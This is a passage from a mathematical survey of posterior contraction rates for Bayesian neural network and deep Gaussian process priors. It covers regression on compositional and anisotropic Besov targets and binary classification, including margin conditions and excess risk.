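| β = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.749 (0.630 to 0.879) | 0.639 (0.609 to 0.670) |
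| β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.707 (0.575 to 0.839) | 0.818 (0.791 to 0.846) |

The errors fell at least as fast as the theory guarantees, but this is a weak test of the rate. The error did not follow a single power law. For β = 1, it was still 0.091 at n = 256, hardly better than the 0.095 of the best constant function. It then fell to 0.011 by n = 1,024, as the posterior began to capture the two humps, and this drop inflates the exponent for the full range. The targets are also easier than the worst case. The function with β = 1/2 is rough only at 0, 1/2 and 1, and a network can place its kinks near those points.

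The fits were least accurate at the notch. Nguyen and colleagues plotted pointwise 95 percent credible intervals for one data set per target at n = 1,024 and n = 4,096, and none of the intervals at x = 1/2 contained the true value of zero. With uniform weights and n = 4,096, the interval there was 0.194 to 0.593 for β = 1/2 and 0.026 to 0.299 for β = 1. Gaussian weights gave similar intervals. These misses are compatible with the theorem because an error over such a narrow feature adds little to the integrated squared error. For β = 1/2, a fit that stayed flat at 0.4 across the notch and was perfect elsewhere would have an integrated squared error of only about 0.0014.

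## Targets with low-dimensional structure

For functions of ten variables with β = 2, the minimax rate $n^{-1/7}$ is still about 0.14 at a million observations. The most common way to improve on it is to assume that $f_0$ is a composition of functions that each depend on a few variables.

### Compositions and their minimax rate

Castillo and Egels use Schmidt-Hieber's class of compositional functions,

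$$f=g_q\circ g_{q-1}\circ\cdots\circ g_0 .$$

Stage $i$ maps $d_i$ numbers to $d_{i+1}$ numbers. The first stage takes the $d$ inputs, and the last returns a single output. Each output of stage $i$ is a $\beta_i$-Hölder function of at most $t_i$ of that stage's inputs, where the intrinsic dimension $t_i$ can be much smaller than $d_i$.

For example, nine functions of two variables can reduce ten inputs to one number in four stages, if a stage may also pass a number on unchanged. Five of the functions combine the inputs in pairs, and the other four combine the results. Every $t_i$ is then 2.

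An error in an early stage passes through all the later ones, and a rough later stage can enlarge it. If the last stage takes a square root, so that $\beta_q=1/2$, an error of 0.0001 near zero becomes an error of 0.01. In general, stage k turns an error of size e into one of order $e^{\min(\beta_k,1)}$. Smoothness above 1 gives no further help, because even a very smooth function can pass on an error at full size. The effective smoothness of stage i accounts for everything that happens after it:

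$$\beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{k=i+1}^{q}\min(\beta_k,1).$$

Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax rate over the class is

$$\max_{0\le i\le q}\ n^{-\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)} .$$

Schmidt-Hieber's proof of the lower bound requires every earlier stage to have at least $t_i$ variables. The hardest stage determines the rate, and the number of stages affects only the constants.

If all nine functions in the example have β = 2, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, or 0.01 at a million observations. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data, compared with 128 times for a general function of ten variables. Without the structure, reaching 0.01 would take $10^{14}$ observations.

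One rough function can undo much of this gain. If the last stage has smoothness 1/2, its term is $n^{-1/6}$, or 0.1. The earlier stages have effective smoothness 1 and terms of $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.032, so the rate is the larger term, 0.1. If the last two stages both have smoothness 1/2, the third stage has effective smoothness 1/4 and the rate is 0.25.

Additive functions, $\sum_j g_j(x_j)$, are an especially easy case. The first stage has intrinsic dimension 1, and the second is a sum, which is arbitrarily smooth. The rate is therefore $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ for any fixed number of inputs, which is about 0.004 for β = 2 and a million observations.

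A function usually has several decompositions. An upper bound that holds for each of them also holds for the most favourable one, so nobody has to identify which one that is.

### What each prior has to know

The theorem of Castillo and Egels for Hölder functions is the one-stage case of a theorem for compositions. With the same heavy-tailed weights, the same architecture and the same γ, the fractional posterior contracts at

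$$\max_{0\le i\le q}\Big(\frac{\log^\gamma n}{n}\Big)^{\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)} .$$

The prior does not depend on the number of stages or on their intrinsic dimensions and smoothness. The ordinary posterior contracts at the same rate when the noise variance has a special prior.

The proof approximates each function in the composition by a small network and chains these networks together. A width of $\sqrt n$ is always enough, as it is for a single Hölder function. The required depth grows with the number of stages, since each stage needs a constant multiple of $\log n$ layers. The fixed depth of $\log^{1+\delta} n$ eventually exceeds any such multiple, so the user need not know the number of stages. However, n may have to be very large before this happens. If each of four stages needs $\log n$ layers and $\delta = 0.3$, n must exceed about $10^{44}$.

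Kong and Kim assume that every function in the composition is Lipschitz. Errors then grow only by constant factors from stage to stage, so effective smoothness equals ordinary smoothness. In their first version, the user lists the possible pairs (β, t) of smoothness and dimension for these functions. The network width is proportional to the largest value of $n^{t/\{2(2\beta+t)\}}$ over the listed pairs. With a Gaussian or other common prior on the weights, the ordinary posterior contracts at the slowest rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+t)}$ over those pairs, times $\log^\gamma n$ for any γ > 2.

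Adding pairs to the list as a precaution can therefore weaken the guarantee. With only the pair (2, 2) and a million observations, the width is 10 and the rate is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding the pair (2, 10) raises the width to 139 and the guaranteed rate to 0.14, even if $f_0$ contains no function of ten variables.

Their second version, with a random width, mostly removes this problem. The prior on the width does not depend on the list, so we can apply the theorem with only the pairs that occur in $f_0$. The logarithmic factor and the need for a smoothness range remain, and setting the depth now also requires a maximum dimension.

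### Inputs on a low-dimensional set

The inputs can also have low-dimensional structure. For example, ten measurements that depend on two underlying quantities lie on a two-dimensional surface inside the ten-dimensional cube. Castillo and Egels measure the size of the set containing the inputs by its Minkowski dimension $t^*$. Roughly, the number of cubes of side $r$ needed to cover the set grows like $r^{-t^*}$ as $r$ shrinks. Halving $r$ doubles the number of cubes for a smooth curve, quadruples it for a surface and multiplies it by 1,024 for the whole ten-dimensional cube. The definition also covers fractals, whose dimension need not be a whole number.

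A network has to approximate $f_0$ only on this set. To reach accuracy ε, it can divide the set into cells of side about $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$, which takes about $\varepsilon^{-t^*/\beta}$ cells instead of $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$. Nakada and Imaizumi proved an approximation theorem of this kind in which the weights grow at most polynomially in 1/ε.

For a β-Hölder $f_0$, the fractional posterior then contracts at

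$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+t)}\qquad\text{for every } t>t^* .$$

The printed theorem includes a power of log n, which a slightly smaller t absorbs. It also bounds the Rényi divergence by a multiple of the rate, whereas the theorem for compositions uses the squared rate. The missing square appears to be a misprint, because the proof establishes the prior mass condition at the stated rate, which gives the squared rate for the divergence. With β = 2 and inputs on a surface, the exponent can therefore be as close to 1/3 as we like, as in the pairing example.

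The prior uses neither $t^*$ nor β, but the network has to be much larger. Nakada and Imaizumi's network is sparse, with nonzero weights in unknown positions, so Castillo and Egels increase the width from $\sqrt n$ to n. At n = 10,000, the network has 10 hidden layers and about 900 million weights. Castillo and Egels expect that an approximation theorem for fully connected networks would allow a smaller width.

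Measurement noise usually moves real inputs off the surface. If the noise fills a region of fixed thickness around it, the inputs have full dimension $d$ and the theorem gives no improvement. Castillo and Egels outline an extension to a thin region around a surface of dimension $d^*$, based on an approximation result of Jiao and colleagues. The dimension in the rate would be of order $d^*\log d$, and the thickness would have to shrink slightly faster than the rate. They leave open the bound on the weights that a proof would need.

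### Different smoothness in different directions

A function may be rough in a few inputs and very smooth in the rest. Write $\beta_j$ for the smoothness in direction j, and divide the input cube into boxes with side $b_j$ in that direction. For an error of δ in every direction, we need $b_j=\delta^{1/\beta_j}$, so the number of boxes is

$$\prod_{j=1}^d\delta^{-1/\beta_j}=\delta^{-1/\tilde\beta},\qquad \frac1{\tilde\beta}=\sum_{j=1}^d\frac1{\beta_j}.$$

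Each box contains about $n\delta^{1/\tilde\beta}$ observations. Setting the noise in its average equal to δ gives the minimax rate

$$n^{-\tilde\beta/(2\tilde\beta+1)}=n^{-1/(2+\sum_j1/\beta_j)} .$$

Every direction adds $1/\beta_j$ to the denominator of the exponent, so very smooth directions barely slow the rate. With ten directions of smoothness 2, we recover the rate $n^{-1/7}$. If eight of them have smoothness 20 instead, the rate is $n^{-1/3.4}$, or 0.017 at a million observations. This is also the rate for a function with β = 2 in 2.8 dimensions, so Lee and colleagues call $\min_j\beta_j/\tilde\beta$, here 2.8, the intrinsic dimension.

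Both groups work with anisotropic Besov spaces, which allow different smoothness in each direction and measure it on average, in the $L^p$ norm. Castillo and Egels prove that, for the heavy-tailed prior with width $n$, which does not depend on any of the $\beta_j$, the fractional posterior contracts at $(\log^\gamma n/n)^{\tilde\beta/(2\tilde\beta+1)}$. As before, the printed statement omits the square on the rate for the Rényi divergence, and the proof supplies it.

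The theorem requires p < 2 and $\tilde\beta>1/p$, so $\tilde\beta$ must exceed 1/2. It therefore covers only functions whose minimax rate is faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and it excludes functions with jumps. A function of ten variables with smoothness 2 in every direction is too rough for the theorem, because it has $\tilde\beta=0.2$.

### Besov functions under the ordinary posterior

Lee and colleagues require only $\tilde\beta>\max(1/p-1/2,0)$, and their results hold for the ordinary posterior. A step function of one variable has smoothness 1 for p = 1, so it meets this condition but not the one Castillo and Egels require.

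Their other assumptions are stricter in some respects. The function $f_0$ lies in the unit ball of the Besov space and satisfies $|f_0|\le1$, and the model clips the network's output to [−1, 1]. The noise level must lie in a known interval, and the inputs must have a bounded density on the cube, which rules out inputs confined to a surface.

When $\tilde\beta$ is known, the network has depth of order log n and width of order $N_n=n^{1/(2\tilde\beta+1)}$. A spike-and-slab prior with about $N_n\log n$ nonzero weights then gives the rate

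$$\varepsilon_n=n^{-\tilde\beta/(2\tilde\beta+1)}\log^{3/2}n$$

in $L^2(P_X)$ distance, jointly with the noise variance. The same rate holds in the empirical distance.

They also treat continuous shrinkage priors. Let g be the density of each weight, let B be a bound on the weights of the approximating network, and let $a_n=e^{-L\log n}$. For some constant c > 0, the prior must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
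&\Pr(|\theta_j|>K)\le e^{-cK}\quad\text{for large }K,\\
&g(x)\ge e^{-c\log^2n}\quad\text{for }|x|\le B,\\
&\Pr(|\theta_j|>a_n)=o\big(1/(N_n\log^2n)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The first condition excludes the horseshoe and all other priors with polynomial tails. The third forces nearly every weight to be extremely small. With 14 layers and a million observations, $a_n$ is about $10^{-84}$. One prior that meets all three conditions draws each of the T weights from a fixed Gaussian with probability 1/T and from an extremely narrow distribution otherwise.

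As with Lee and Lee's mixtures, that example may make large weights too common for the stated power of log n. The prior probability of more than about $N_n\log n$ large weights is $e^{-cN_n\log^2n}$, whereas the remainder condition requires $e^{-CN_n\log^3n}$. As before, using a sieve that allows more large weights raises the power to 2, while lowering the probability of the fixed Gaussian to $e^{-c\log^2n}$ keeps it at 3/2.

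When the smoothness is unknown, the priors on network size that close the gap in Polson and Ročková's proof still give the same rate for these targets. With shrinkage priors on the weights, only the width needs such a prior. The user still has to choose a large enough constant for the depth, and how large it must be depends on an upper bound for the largest $\beta_j$.

### Compositions of Besov functions

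In the composite version of the theorem by Lee and colleagues, each stage consists of anisotropic Besov functions of a few variables. For stage k, let $\underline\beta_k$ be the smallest smoothness in any direction, $\tilde\beta_k$ the combined smoothness defined above and $t_k^*=\underline\beta_k/\tilde\beta_k$ the intrinsic dimension. The effective smoothness of stage h is

$$\tilde\beta_h^*=\tilde\beta_h\prod_{k>h}\min\Big(\underline\beta_k-\frac{t_k^*}{p},\,1\Big),$$

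and the posterior contracts at $n^{-\tilde\beta^*/(2\tilde\beta^*+1)}\log^{3/2}n$, where $\tilde\beta^*$ is the smallest of the $\tilde\beta_h^*$. The subtraction of $t_k^*/p$ converts average smoothness into Hölder smoothness, because the worst point of a later stage determines how much it can enlarge an error. Every stage after the first must satisfy $\tilde\beta_k>1/p$ and is therefore continuous, so only the first stage can have jumps.

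Measuring smoothness on average can improve the rate. Suppose the last stage applies $|y-1/2|^{1/2}$ to a sum of twice-smooth functions of one variable each. The root has Hölder smoothness 1/2, so its term in the Hölder theory is $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.032 at a million observations. Because the root is rough only at a single point, its Besov smoothness for $p = 1$ is 3/2, which reduces its term to $n^{-3/8}$, or 0.006. The root still enlarges errors from earlier stages, so the inner functions have effective smoothness 1 and determine the rate, $n^{-1/3}$, or 0.01.

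The theorem also covers products of one-variable functions. The indicator function of a box with sides parallel to the axes is a product of step functions, so the posterior contracts around it at the rate $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, in any fixed dimension.

A separate assumption covers other orientations by allowing a linear map followed by one anisotropic Besov function. Lee and colleagues give the example of a function that jumps at $x_1=1/2$ and varies smoothly in $x_2$, for which the rate is close to $n^{-1/3}$. Rotating the function by 45 degrees makes it rough in both coordinates, and applying the Besov theorem directly would then give only about $n^{-1/4}$. But the network's first layer can undo the rotation, so the rate stays close to $n^{-1/3}$.

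Lee and colleagues write that their procedure learns the depth of the composition from the data. This holds only if the network is deep enough to begin with. Each stage adds to the required network depth, so choosing the constant in that depth also requires an upper bound on the number of stages.

The table compares the results for the pairing example with β = 2 and a million observations, for which the minimax rate is 0.01. The bounds include logarithmic factors but omit constant factors. The bounds for Castillo and Egels use Cauchy weights and δ = 0.1.

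| Prior | Posterior | What the user must supply, besides a bound on $\lvert f_0\rvert$ | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Castillo and Egels | fractional | nothing further | 0.16 |
| Lee and colleagues | ordinary | limits on smoothness and number of stages, range of the noise level | 0.51 |
| Kong and Kim, fixed width | ordinary | list of smoothness–dimension pairs | 1.9 |
| Kong and Kim, random width | ordinary | range of smoothness, largest dimension | 7.1 |

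Without the compositional structure, the first bound would be 0.46, so the improvement at this sample size is about threefold. The minimax rates differ by a factor of 14.

### Gaussian processes, single and deep

Gaussian processes are the standard Bayesian alternative to networks for regression. Under a Gaussian process prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors*, cite a proof that for some compositions the posterior under a single Gaussian process contracts more slowly than the minimax rate by a factor polynomial in the sample size n. One limitation of these priors is that, for a fixed covariance, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the outputs with weights that depend only on the inputs, so the weights cannot adapt to structure that only the outputs reveal.

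A deep Gaussian process is a composition of Gaussian processes. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber first draw a structure, which specifies the number of stages, the variables each function uses and the smoothness of each stage. They then draw a Gaussian process for every function in that structure. Composition makes the draws rougher. For example, a Brownian path has smoothness just below 1/2, and the composition of two independent paths has smoothness just below 1/4. To control this roughness, they keep only draws that lie close to a Hölder ball of known radius K.

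The ordinary posterior then contracts at the compositional minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. The user does not need to know the structure but must know K and a range that contains every smoothness index. The logarithmic factors include $(\log n)^{1+\log K}$, which is about 5,800 for K = 10 and a million observations.

The prior must also penalize complicated structures. Let D be the total number of variables over all stages, including the inputs and the output. The probability of a structure contains the factor

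$$\exp\big\{-n\varepsilon_n^2-e^{e^{D}}\big\},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the rate for that structure. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber prove that the posterior concentrates on structures with D at most log(2 log n). With ten inputs, D is at least 11, so n must exceed about $10^{13{,}000}$ before any structure meets this limit. A known upper bound on D removes the double exponential and replaces $(\log n)^{1+\log K}$ by K raised to that bound. In the pairing example D is 21, so for K = 10 the new factor is at least $10^{21}$.

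They describe the construction as a proof of concept, because a sampler would have to search over structures and restrict its draws to those near the Hölder ball. The heavy-tailed network prior needs neither step, since for large enough n a single architecture contains good approximations to every composition in the class.

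## Classification: what carries over from regression and what changes

With binary outcomes, each $Y_i$ is 0 or 1 and the network models the logit:

$$\Pr(Y_i=1\mid X_i)=p_0(X_i),\qquad p_0=\phi\circ f_0,\qquad \phi(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A logit of 0 means even odds, a logit of 2 means a probability of 0.88, and a logit of 5 means 0.993. For a network f, write $p_f=\phi\circ f$. The likelihood is then

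$$\prod_{i=1}^n p_f(X_i)^{Y_i}\{1-p_f(X_i)\}^{1-Y_i}.$$

The observations are still independent, and the theorems assume that the logit $f_0$ is smooth. A bounded β-Hölder logit gives a β-Hölder probability $p_0$, because φ has derivatives of every order. The target rate is therefore still $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

### What replaces the noise variance

Write Δ = f − $f_0$. The log-likelihood ratio between f and the truth is

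$$\log R_n(f)=\sum_i\{Y_i-p_0(X_i)\}\Delta(X_i)-\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(X_i),$$

where KL(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Bernoulli distributions at x. In regression with unit noise, the normal error $\xi_i$ stood in place of $Y_i-p_0(X_i)$ and Δ²/2 in place of KL.

The new error has variance $p_0(1-p_0)$, which $f_0$ determines, so there is no separate noise variance to estimate. A Taylor expansion gives

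$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\Delta^2,$$

with p evaluated at some logit between $f_0$ and f. A label therefore carries about as much information on the logit as a Gaussian outcome with noise variance 1/{p(1 − p)}. That is 4 at even odds, 22 at a logit of 3 and 150 at a logit of 5.

Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, KL never exceeds Δ²/8, and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio never exceeds Δ²/4 per observation. Both are smaller than in regression with unit noise. Every function within $\varepsilon_n$ of $f_0$ in supremum norm is thus close enough in likelihood, and the prior mass bounds from regression apply unchanged. (Lee and colleagues print the corresponding inequality without the square on the distance, but their proof needs the square, and this calculation supplies it.)

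### Hellinger distance and the role of bounded logits

The tests for regression relied on normal noise. Hellinger distance provides tests for any likelihood. To compare $f_0$ with a single alternative f, reject $f_0$ when f has the larger likelihood. If $f_0$ is true, this goes wrong with probability at most $e^{-nh_n^2/2}$, where $h_n^2$ averages over the observations the quantity

$$h^2=\big(\sqrt{p_f}-\sqrt{p_0}\big)^2+\big(\sqrt{1-p_f}-\sqrt{1-p_0}\big)^2 .$$

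Ghosal and van der Vaart's general theorem extends such tests to small balls around f.

At every input, and for any two logits, the distances satisfy

$$|p_f-p_0|\ \le\ h\ \le\ \tfrac14|f-f_0| .$$

The left inequality converts a Hellinger rate into a rate for the class probabilities. The right inequality, applied to pairs of networks, converts a cover of the networks into a cover in Hellinger distance. Together they let us use the regression calculations with the general theorem.

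If both logits stay in [−F, F], the chain also runs backwards:

$$|f-f_0|\le\frac{(1+e^F)^2}{e^F}\,|p_f-p_0| .$$

All three distances are then equivalent, so contraction in Hellinger distance implies contraction in squared error for the logit. The constant rises from 5 for F = 1 to 22 for F = 3 and 150 for F = 5. Near a probability of 0.993, an error of 0.001 in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.14 in the logit.

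Kong and Kim therefore assume $|f_0|\le F$ for a known F and clip the network's logit to [−F, F]. Their sieve is the whole model, since there are no large noise variances to exclude. They use F to compare Hellinger distance with the error in the probabilities, and to bound a covering number using a VC dimension, a step that requires bounded functions.

Both uses look avoidable if we only want the class probabilities. The functions $\sqrt{p_f}$ and $\sqrt{1-p_f}$ lie between 0 and 1 without clipping. Each is a monotone function of $f$, so the VC bound for the networks applies to them too. The covering condition then holds for unclipped networks, and the user needs no bound on $f_0$.

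| | Regression, unit noise | Binary classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error term | normal, variance 1 | $Y-p_0$, variance $p_0(1-p_0)$ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Δ²/2 | at most Δ²/8 |
| Further parameter | noise variance, if unknown | none |
| Hellinger distance bounds squared error | for bounded functions | always, for the probabilities |
| Posterior mean | may not exist without clipping | always exists, for the probabilities |

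The last row matters for prediction because the average of $p_f$ over the posterior is the predictive probability of class 1. This average exists even when the logit has no mean because of Cauchy weights.

### Four theorems for binary outcomes

Four of the priors from earlier sections have contraction theorems for this model, all for the ordinary posterior. Kong and colleagues, Kong and Kim, and Lee and colleagues bound the $L^2(P_X)$ distance between $p_f$ and $p_0$, while Sun and colleagues bound the Hellinger distance. The last column gives the rate for β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, including the log factor at its limiting power but omitting constants. The minimax rate in the same setting is 0.032.

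| Work | Prior | Power of log n | Adaptive | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and colleagues | masked nodes, heavy-tailed weights | above 5/2 | yes | 22 |
| Kong and Kim, fixed width | Gaussian and most other densities | above 2 | no | 6.0 |
| Kong and Kim, random width | the same | above 5/2 | yes, given a range for β | 22 |
| Lee and colleagues | spike-and-slab or shrinkage | 3/2 | yes, with priors on network size | 1.6 |
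| Sun and colleagues | Gaussian mixture | 3β/(2β + d) | yes, for a large enough architecture | 0.23 |

Every power of the logarithm is the same as in regression. But an error in a probability can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.6 or 22 is uninformative.

Sun and colleagues' entry again combines their general theorem with Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem. In regression, this was difficult because Hellinger distance had to be converted to squared error. In classification, the conversion follows directly from $|p_f-p_0|\le h$.

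The papers make different assumptions about the logit. Kong and colleagues require β < d and a known bound F. Kong and Kim also require the bound but allow any β. Lee and colleagues keep their regression assumption $|f_0|\le1$, which puts every true class probability between 0.27 and 0.73. Clipping limits their network's predicted probabilities to the same range. Their method should work with any other known bound, though the constants would get worse.

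The results for structured targets also carry over. Kong and Kim cover logits that are compositions of functions of few variables, and Lee and colleagues cover anisotropic and composite Besov logits, including ones with jumps. The logit must have the assumed structure, which is a natural requirement when evidence from different inputs adds up on the log-odds scale. For example, if the logit is a sum of ten twice-smooth terms, the rate is $n^{-2/5}$ up to logarithmic factors, even though the probability is not additive.

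### Heavy-tailed weights

There are two ways to prove a classification theorem for the ordinary posterior with heavy-tailed weights. Kong and colleagues combine these weights with masks that switch off most nodes. Kong and Kim allow Cauchy weights in a dense network, provided its width either matches the smoothness or has a strongly penalizing prior.

Neither theorem covers the oversized network of Castillo and Egels. In regression, they return to the ordinary posterior by placing a special prior on the noise variance. That method is unavailable in classification because the Bernoulli model has no variance parameter. Raising the Bernoulli likelihood to a power η gives a Bernoulli likelihood with logit ηf times a factor that also depends on f, and no prior on a separate parameter can absorb that factor.

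Fractional posteriors are much easier to handle. Nguyen and colleagues prove their results for Gaussian regression and say that other models would need their own arguments about likelihood neighbourhoods and the loss. For the Bernoulli model, the inequalities above provide both. If $f$ is within $\varepsilon_n$ of $f_0$ in supremum norm, the KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon_n^2/8$, and Hoeffding's inequality controls the sum of the bounded errors $Y_i-p_0(X_i)$. The lower bound on the denominator is therefore the same as in regression, and the bound on the numerator holds for any likelihood. Under the same prior mass condition, the fractional posterior contracts in Rényi divergence at the same rate and with the same constant as in regression.

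At η = 1/2, $D_\eta$ is at least the squared Hellinger distance, which is at least the squared $L^2(P_X)$ error of the probabilities. With C = 1 in the prior mass condition, nearly all posterior draws have class probabilities within about $1.8\,\varepsilon_n$ of the truth in $L^2(P_X)$. This result requires no clipping and no bound on $f_0$.

The heavy-tailed prior of Castillo and Egels thus adapts in classification at the same rate as in regression, for every β. The fixed prior of Nguyen and colleagues also has the same rate in both settings, for β up to 1.

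Agapiou and colleagues likewise write that their results for fractional posteriors hold much more generally than in the Gaussian models they treat. The prior on their shallow network, whose weights become heavier-tailed as n grows, puts enough mass near every $f_0$ of smoothness up to 2 for the same argument to apply. Classification with these priors remains open for the ordinary posterior (η = 1).

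### From probabilities to labels

Many users want a label rather than a probability. The obvious rule predicts class 1 wherever the estimated probability $\hat p$ is at least 1/2. The best possible rule does the same with the true probability $p_0$. Even the best rule makes mistakes, because the labels are random, so the relevant measure is the excess risk, which is the obvious rule's probability of a wrong label minus the best rule's.

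At an input x, predicting 1 is wrong with probability $1-p_0(x)$ and predicting 0 is wrong with probability $p_0(x)$. Choosing the worse label therefore adds $|2p_0(x)-1|$, and

$$\text{excess risk}=2\,E\big[\,|p_0(X)-\tfrac12|\ ;\ \hat p\text{ and }p_0\text{ on opposite sides of }\tfrac12\big].$$

If the two are on opposite sides, $p_0$ is no farther from 1/2 than it is from $\hat p$. Hence

$$\text{excess risk}\ \le\ 2\,E|\hat p(X)-p_0(X)|\ \le\ 2\,\|\hat p-p_0\|_{L^2(P_X)} .$$

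Suppose $p_0=0.6$ at some input. An estimate of 0.52 is off by 0.08 but still gives the right label. An estimate of 0.49 is off by 0.11 and gives the wrong label, which raises the probability of a mistake by 0.2, less than twice the estimate's error.

This inequality holds for each posterior draw, so contraction at rate $\varepsilon_n$ for the probabilities implies contraction at the same rate for the excess risk. The predictive probability also converges at this rate, under the usual condition for posterior means that the posterior mass far from the truth vanishes fast enough. A majority vote over posterior draws has excess risk at most twice the average over draws, because wherever the vote is wrong, at least half of the draws are wrong too.

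Lee and colleagues state a corollary that gives the same rate and log power for labels as for probabilities. Their printed definition of "excess risk" is the misclassification probability itself, without subtracting that of the best rule. The corollary can't be true under this definition, because every rule errs at least 27 percent of the time when $|f_0|\le1$. If the best rule's misclassification probability is subtracted, the corollary follows from the inequality above.

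Without further assumptions, the rate for labels is no better than the rate for probabilities. In *Minimax nonparametric classification*, which Lee and colleagues cite for this step, Yang (1999) showed that predicting labels and estimating probabilities are equally hard over many classes of smooth functions. In the hard cases, $p_0$ is very close to 1/2 over much of the input space.

### The margin condition

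Tsybakov's margin condition limits how often such inputs occur. For some exponent q ≥ 0 and constant C, it requires

$$P\big(0<|p_0(X)-\tfrac12|\le t\big)\le C\,t^q\qquad\text{for all }t>0 .$$

Taking q = 0 imposes no restriction. If the inputs have a bounded density and $p_0$ crosses 1/2 with a nonzero slope, the set where $p_0$ is within t of 1/2 is a band of width proportional to t, so the condition holds with q = 1. If $p_0$ stays bounded away from 1/2, the condition holds for every q.

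The condition improves the conversion from squared error. Let ε be the $L^2(P_X)$ error of $\hat p$ and pick a threshold t. Inputs with $p_0$ within t of 1/2 contribute at most $2Ct^{1+q}$ to the excess risk. At other inputs, a wrong label requires an error $|\hat p-p_0|$ above t, and these errors contribute at most 2ε²/t. Setting $t^{2+q}=\varepsilon^2$ balances the two terms and gives

$$\text{excess risk}\ \lesssim\ \varepsilon^{2(1+q)/(2+q)} .$$

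The exponent on ε rises from 1 at q = 0 to 4/3 at q = 1, and approaches 2 as q grows. This improves all the contraction theorems for class probabilities, and requires neither a change to the prior nor knowledge of q. However, the exponent also applies to the logarithmic factors, so for q = 1 the factor $\log^{3/2}n$ in the theorem of Lee and colleagues becomes $\log^2n$.

This is still slower than the best possible rate. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) found that the optimal excess risk for β-Hölder probabilities is

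$$n^{-(1+q)\beta/\{(2+q)\beta+d\}}$$

for general input distributions. If the input density is bounded above and below, it improves to $n^{-(1+q)\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, as long as qβ ≤ d. The table shows the case β = 2 and d = 4, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Excess risk | n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No margin condition | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.032 |
| q = 1, converted from $L^2$ contraction | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.010 |
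| q = 1, optimal for general inputs | $n^{-2/5}$ | 0.0040 |
| q = 1, optimal with density bounded above and below | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0010 |

An $L^2$ rate does not determine where the errors occur. They could all lie in the band where $p_0$ is close to 1/2, which is the worst place for them, so the conversion to excess risk has to allow for that case. If $\hat p$ were within δ of $p_0$ everywhere, wrong labels could occur only where $p_0$ is within δ of 1/2, and the excess risk would be at most $2C\delta^{1+q}$. With δ of order $n^{-1/4}$ and q = 1, this bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Audibert and Tsybakov use this argument with local polynomial estimators, whose error at a typical input rarely exceeds a multiple of the minimax rate.

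None of the four Bayesian theorems gives either of the optimal rates for q = 1. A contraction theorem in supremum norm would give the faster rate up to logarithmic factors, but all four use averaged distances. Errors can be larger at some inputs than at others, as at the notch in the regression simulation of Nguyen and colleagues.

Another way to get a faster rate is to target the labels directly, as Kim, Ohn and Kim (2021) do in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* by training networks with the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf)$ for labels y = ±1. Lee and colleagues suggest a Bayesian extension of this approach but leave it to future work because a matching likelihood is difficult to find. The natural candidate, $e^{-\max(0,1-yf)}$, does not define a probability model for the label because its sum over the two labels varies with f, from 0.74 at f = 0 to 1.14 at f =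 1.

Jumps in $p_0$ can make labels easier to predict. Suppose the logit is $c$ inside a box and $-c$ outside. Then $p_0$ differs from 1/2 by at least some $t_0>0$ everywhere, and the excess risk is at most $2\varepsilon^2/t_0$. The theorem of Lee and colleagues gives $\varepsilon$ of order $n^{-1/3}\log^{3/2}n$ for such a logit, provided $c$ is small enough for their assumptions. The excess risk is then of order $n^{-2/3}\log^3n$ in any fixed dimension. A continuous $p_0$ that takes values on both sides of 1/2 must equal 1/2 somewhere, so it can't have such a gap.

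### Probabilities near 0 or 1

A model with bounded logits cannot assign a label probability 0 or 1. If $p_0=1$ in some region and the model clips logits to $[-F,F]$ with $F=5$, its predicted probability there cannot exceed about 0.993, however much data arrive. Clipping at bounds centred on zero never changes a logit's sign, so it doesn't change the label that a given draw predicts. Inputs with $p_0=1$ are also easy to classify, since $p_0$ is far from 1/2.

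For estimating class probabilities, raising the clipping level $F$ helps where $p_0$ is exactly 0 or 1. At such an input, the divergence of a clipped logit of the right sign can be as small as about $e^{-F}$, so $F$ of order $\log n$ is enough to bring it down to the square of the minimax rate. With $\beta = 2$, $d = 4$ and a million observations, that square is 0.001, which $F = 6.9$ achieves. Inputs where $p_0$ approaches 0 gradually are harder. If $p_0(x)=x^2$ near zero, the logit is about $2 \log x$, which is unbounded and increasingly steep, so the Hölder assumption on the logit fails even though $p_0$ is smooth.

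The likelihood is also more sensitive to errors when the true probability is near 0 or 1. An error of 0.01 gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0002 when the true probability is 0.51 and the prediction is 0.50, but about 80 times as much, 0.016, when the true probability is 0.011 and the prediction is 0.001.

Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2022) worked out the consequences for non-Bayesian networks in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*. They assume that the class probabilities themselves are smooth, not the logits, and fit sparse networks by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood. Since a predicted probability very close to zero can make the Kullback–Leibler risk infinite, they cap the log ratio inside it at a constant. They then assume a small-value bound for every class k,

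$$P\big(p_k(X)\le t\big)\le C\,t^\alpha .$$

This resembles the margin condition, but it concerns inputs near 0 instead of near 1/2. For α between 0 and 1, the capped divergence converges at

$$n^{-(1+\alpha)\beta/\{(1+\alpha)\beta+d\}}$$

up to logarithmic factors.

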